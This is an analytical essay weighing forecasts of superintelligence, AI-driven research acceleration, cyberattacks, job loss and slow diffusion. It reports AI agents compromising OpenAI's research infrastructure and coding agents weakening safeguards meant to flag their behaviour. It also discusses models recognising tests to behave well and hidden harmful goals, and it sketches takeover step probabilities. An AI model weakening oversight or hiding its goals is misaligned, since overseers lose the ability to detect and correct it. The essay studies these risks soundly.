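| Pace from December 2026 | Months still to go | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | December 2029 |
| 0.75 | 24 | December 2028 |
| 1.0 | 18 | June 2028 |
| 1.5 | 12 | December 2027 |

A constant pace is especially doubtful here. Many of the quantities behind the 75%, such as revenue and computing power, can grow whether or not AI does any research. But in the scenario's last year, AI improves AI, and each improvement speeds up the next. If that feedback is stronger or weaker than the scenario assumes, the events of that year will take less or more than a year, and we can't tell which from the grades for 2025.

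In the November forecast, Lifland and colleagues put AI's contribution to the pace of progress five months ahead of the scenario. On that measure, events had covered 24 of the 33 months by November 2026, and the other nine would end in August 2027. The same scenario therefore gives August 2027 or December 2028, depending on which measurement the assessor extrapolates.

They also used several methods to date the "superhuman AI researcher", the AI that a company would choose over its whole human research staff:

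| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, limited to runs that match the latest estimate of AI's contribution | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in "research taste" | July or September 2027 |
| Extending AI's growing effect on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

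The dates fall within about a year and a half of one another, but they aren't independent. Most of the methods rely on a single outside assessment of Anthropic or on data that Anthropic supplied, so an error in either source could shift several dates together. For the date cell, "2027 to 2030" is about as precise as the evidence allows, and even that range assumes the events happen in the story's order.

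### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The outside assessment is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The November forecast is based on the assessment's estimate of a doubled pace, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors.

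Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which suit AI better than open-ended research does.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that even a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the methods have to supply all of the extra progress. Let a be the overall pace compared with the old one, and s the share of the old progress that came from better methods. The methods must then improve m times as fast as before:

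m = 1 + (a − 1)/s

With a = 2 and s between a half and two-thirds, m is 2.5 to 3, which is Cotra's range. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, output grows with the square root of each, so the researchers' own work must speed up by a factor of m². Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts this at 4 to 9 times. She then raises it to about 10, because fast progress uses up the easiest ideas sooner.

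The same steps magnify any error in the first number. With s at a half, and leaving out the last adjustment:

| Overall pace | Pace of better methods (m) | Speed-up of researchers' work (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 9 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 |

METR's range therefore allows anything from modest help to a transformation. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to her figure. Their reports give her figure some support, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

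A survey inside OpenAI gives a much lower figure. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, the agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7. A tenfold speed-up would justify giving up 90%. The question was hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to trade away colleagues, so 1.7 is probably too low. Still, that reluctance can't easily explain the gap between 1.7 and 10. Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI, or one of the estimates may be badly wrong.

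OpenAI's latest figures show agents improving fast but unevenly. Agents succeeded without help on an estimated 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of jobs that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If their success rates kept rising at the March-to-October pace, measured in log-odds, they would reach about 87% by December 2027 for both two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks.

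Each of these trends is extrapolated from only two data points, and OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If the trends hold, agents would be very useful but would still need people. With an 87% success rate on day-long tasks, an agent would complete a project of 20 such tasks without help only 6% of the time (0.87²⁰). This assumes that failures are independent and final, so an agent that notices its own mistakes would do better. The worksheet's threshold, failure on a third of day-long tasks at the end of 2027, is a fair test because agents that failed that often would be clearly behind a trend that is itself barely fast enough for the scenario.

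Google DeepMind has made conflicting statements about whether AI is speeding up its own development. In October it reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model scored above the company's trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

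Both statements could be true if the help became important only recently, or if "major factor" includes help too small to show up in an index. The October statement deserves more weight because it refers to a measurement. It also shows that the main difficulty is determining how much of an acceleration AI caused. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, whereas Google attributed its own above-trend result to causes other than AI.

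Informed people fill in this cell very differently. Naam, whose critique of task lengths appears in the previous section, expects much slower progress. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to METR's findings. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Asking every leading company OpenAI's headcount question twice a year would help settle the disagreement. By definition, the superhuman AI researcher milestone is reached when the answer is 100%.

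### Whether people would notice and stop

Faster research isn't dangerous by itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe. The rest of the scenario depends on AI having harmful goals that its developers miss.

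The most detailed public case against that is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Its argument is a chain of eight claims, much like the list of premises an assessor would write for a scenario. One claim is that severe, general misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Four arguments support it: the record of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the details of how Anthropic trained the current models, and direct tests of the models.

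The combined strength of four arguments depends on whether they can fail for the same reason. In an invented example, an assessor starts at even odds of hidden misalignment, and each argument cuts those odds to a third. If the arguments are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1%. If they all share a weakness, they count as little more than one argument, and the probability is still about 25%. The model's ability to recognise tests and behave well during them could be such a weakness, at least for the arguments that rely on observed behaviour. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

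Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from the July models was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

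This weakens the third row of the worksheet. Limited ability is a good reason to feel safe in 2026, but the first two rows contain predictions that the limit will disappear. If those predictions come true, this reason will stop applying at the point when the scenario requires it to.

Lesser incidents have occurred, though none resembles the story's patient deception. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. These incidents show that agents sometimes act against their developers' controls, but outsiders can't calculate a rate because they don't know how many times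 agents had the chance.

The response to them is evidence for the fourth row. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, then resumed it with tighter security. Its researchers' safety work, measured in working weeks, rose by 77% between January and September. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and for mandatory safety rules. An optimist would say that people noticed the problem, stopped and repaired it. A pessimist would say that OpenAI gave up little by pausing for two weeks, and that the committee in the story would have to give up much more. Both are right about the facts, and a longer pause that required a real sacrifice would be the first strong evidence for the optimist.

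To find the cell that matters most, the assessor can give each step a probability, then change one at a time. Every number here is an illustration, and each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Middle figure | Low and high figures | Resulting chance of the whole story |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces a company's researchers by the end of 2028 | 70% | 30% and 90% | 1.8% to 5.4% |
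| It has harmful goals that developers miss | 30% | 5% and 70% | 0.7% to 9.8% |
| People keep it running | 50% | 20% and 80% | 1.7% to 6.7% |
| It takes control for good | 40% | 10% and 80% | 1.1% to 8.4% |

The middle figures multiply to 4.2%. Varying the first step across its range changes the total by a factor of three, while varying the second changes it by a factor of 14, though the first gets most of the public attention. The ranges are invented, but the second step seems more uncertain, because people have benchmarks, revenue and staff surveys to argue about for the first and very little direct evidence for the second. The steps are also linked, because if AI replaces researchers in 2027 rather than 2035, safety researchers have less time. Someone who raises the first figure should probably raise the second and third too, as with the premises in Carlsmith's estimate.

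### Three scenarios in brief

The table below applies the same columns to three scenarios that need very different numbers of people: a cyberattack run mostly by AI, mass unemployment, and a forecast that AI's effects will be slow. The thresholds and the dates in the first and third rows are illustrative.

| Claim | Date | Base rate or trend | Depends on | Who must adopt or act | Likely response | Would count against it |
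|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack run mostly by AI costs at least $10 billion | End of 2028 | One attack of that size since 2017; hacking ability rising fast | Attackers get a strong model without its safeguards | One group | Faster repairs, also with AI | Attackers have had models as good as the best of 2026 for a year, and losses haven't risen |
| AI pushes US unemployment to 10% | May 2030 | Three such peaks since 1948, none caused by a new technology | AI can do whole jobs, and employers cut staff instead of producing more | A large share of employers | Retraining, regulation and resistance from staff | Jobs most exposed to AI keep pace with others through 2028 |
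| AI's economic effects take decades | 2035, as a first test | Electric motors took about 40 years to transform factories | Firms must reorganise, and AI can't do it for them | Most firms must move slowly | AI companies try to make adoption easier | US productivity grows by over 4% a year for three years |

### A large AI-enabled cyberattack

The most costly cyberattack on record is probably NotPetya, which Russian military hackers aimed at Ukraine in 2017. It spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. One of the ten years from 2017 to 2026 therefore had an attack that large, and the reasoning behind Laplace's rule gives a 30% chance of another by the end of 2028. Counting from 2007 instead gives 17%. These figures are also illustrations, and they cover attacks with or without AI.

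AI models' abilities are moving far outside their old range. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports tests of two OpenAI models on a simulated company network. Both broke in unaided in every run they completed, and a median run by the newer model cost $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. But the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access. The result shows what an attacker could do with an unrestricted model against a company that isn't defending its network.

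The number of newly recorded software flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The share that attackers exploited held steady at about 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws rose from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. These counts don't measure damage, though, and many of the new flaws may be trivial.

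This scenario deserves attention even if most criminals never use AI this way, because one capable group is enough, as it was for ransomware (see the adoption column). Defence requires action by far more people, since thousands of firms must install each repair and an attacker can look for one that hasn't. Attackers also need an unrestricted model, which they would have during 2027 if openly available models stay three to six months behind the leaders, as they were in mid-2026.

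The damage threshold affects the verdict most. A ransom gang has no reason to cause $10 billion of damage, because it profits from victims who can recover and pay. NotPetya caused that much because a state wanted to destroy data and lost control of how far its program spread. A security specialist who expects more gangs might therefore predict many more attacks but few huge ones, while someone worried about states or runaway programs would put the chance of a huge attack much higher. Lowering the threshold to $100 million would remove most of this disagreement, but the scenario would then be close to ordinary crime. The institute could also narrow the range of estimates by repeating its test against active defenders.

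### Rapid mass job loss

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Mullins would not have counted this as a forecast, because Amodei said "could". As a scenario, it has a clear threshold and a deadline of May 2030.

American unemployment has reached 10% three times since 1948, in 1982, 2009 and 2020. Laplace's rule, applied to the 78 years to 2025, gives a 5% chance of another episode each year, or about 16% by May 2030. Deep recessions caused the first two episodes and a pandemic caused the third, so 10% unemployment in 2029 would not by itself show that AI was responsible. The resolution rule therefore has to compare jobs that AI can do with jobs it can't.

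*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) is the best-known comparison of employment across occupations with different exposure to AI. It used payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to others, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Yet the Yale Budget Lab found no clear disruption in the American job market as a whole in October 2025, and unemployment was around 4.5% late that year. AI agents have improved enormously since then, so an assessor should update the employment evidence first.

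A rise in unemployment from 4.5% to 10% would mean about nine million more people out of work. About five million Americans leave or lose a job in an ordinary month, so employers could raise unemployment a great deal without mass layoffs, just by not replacing people. This would hurt young applicants first, as in the payroll study. For unemployment to reach 10%, however, a large share of employers would have to do this at about the same time, and the people who lost out would have to be unable to find other work quickly.

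Use of AI agents is spreading. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who weren't software developers. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take a skilled person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Use was nearly universal inside OpenAI but lower and more uneven elsewhere. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, and the data cover only its own product.

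The number of people using a technology doesn't establish its effects. In El Salvador, people downloaded the bitcoin app and then stopped paying with it. With AI, people may use agents every day and still keep their jobs. In OpenAI's legal department, the median employee's AI output, measured in words, grew 13-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, but that doesn't establish whether the company needs fewer lawyers.

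The verdict depends most on what employers do with the extra output. If AI halves the cost of legal work, firms can employ half as many lawyers or sell twice as much advice. Economists who study past technologies tend to expect a good deal of this growth in sales, along with new kinds of jobs. People who expect AI to do all office work reply that AI would do the new jobs too. Lifland and colleagues estimate a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Even if it arrived at the end of 2027, employers would have only 29 months to reorganise before Amodei's last date, so a reader can accept that forecast and still expect unemployment to stay below 10% until after 2030.

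### A forecast of slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who studied the 78 election deepfakes, reach a calmer conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They argue that inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it are separate steps, and that the last is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged whole buildings around the motors. Safety requirements slow adoption further in uses where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine.

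A calm forecast needs the same checks as an alarming one. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast assumes that nearly every firm in the economy will adopt AI slowly, and assuming slow adoption isn't inherently safer than assuming fast adoption. Mora's team overestimated Bitcoin's growth by using adoption curves from technologies that had spread faster than Bitcoin could. Narayanan and Kapoor could make the opposite mistake by relying on examples of technologies that needed new wiring and new buildings. Software needs neither, and a capable AI agent might itself help reorganise firms.

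Their best evidence concerns how much people use AI, rather than how many have tried it. In an August 2024 survey they cite, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it helped with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. OpenAI made a similar observation in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), even though it expects superintelligence. It wrote that AI passed the popular version of the Turing test and "not much about the world changed".

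Revenue is one way to track this cell. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue passed $100 billion a year in July 2026, which is less than a thousandth of world output. If it tripled every year, it would reach $2.7 trillion by July 2029, or a little over 2% of world output. Customers would hardly pay that much for something they had barely begun to use, so "decades" would look wrong. If growth slowed to 30% a year, revenue would be about $220 billion by then, and Narayanan and Kapoor would look right. Both paths start from the same figures, so well-informed people can disagree widely about this forecast.

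Slow diffusion would make mass job loss by 2030 very unlikely. It is much weaker evidence against a large cyberattack, which needs only one group, or the first stages of *AI 2027*, which need only one company whose staff already use agents for almost everything. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms is therefore not a good reason to dismiss loss of control, because that risk depends on adoption inside AI companies.

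Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can keep control of powerful AI with ordinary methods, such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system can reach. Their real disagreement with *AI 2027* is therefore over the third and fourth rows of its worksheet. OpenAI's July incident bears directly on that disagreement. The limits failed and agents compromised the infrastructure, but people found out and shut the service down. Narayanan and Kapoor's view will gain support if companies keep catching such failures as their agents become more capable. A serious failure that outsiders discovered after a company's own monitoring had missed it for months would count heavily against them.
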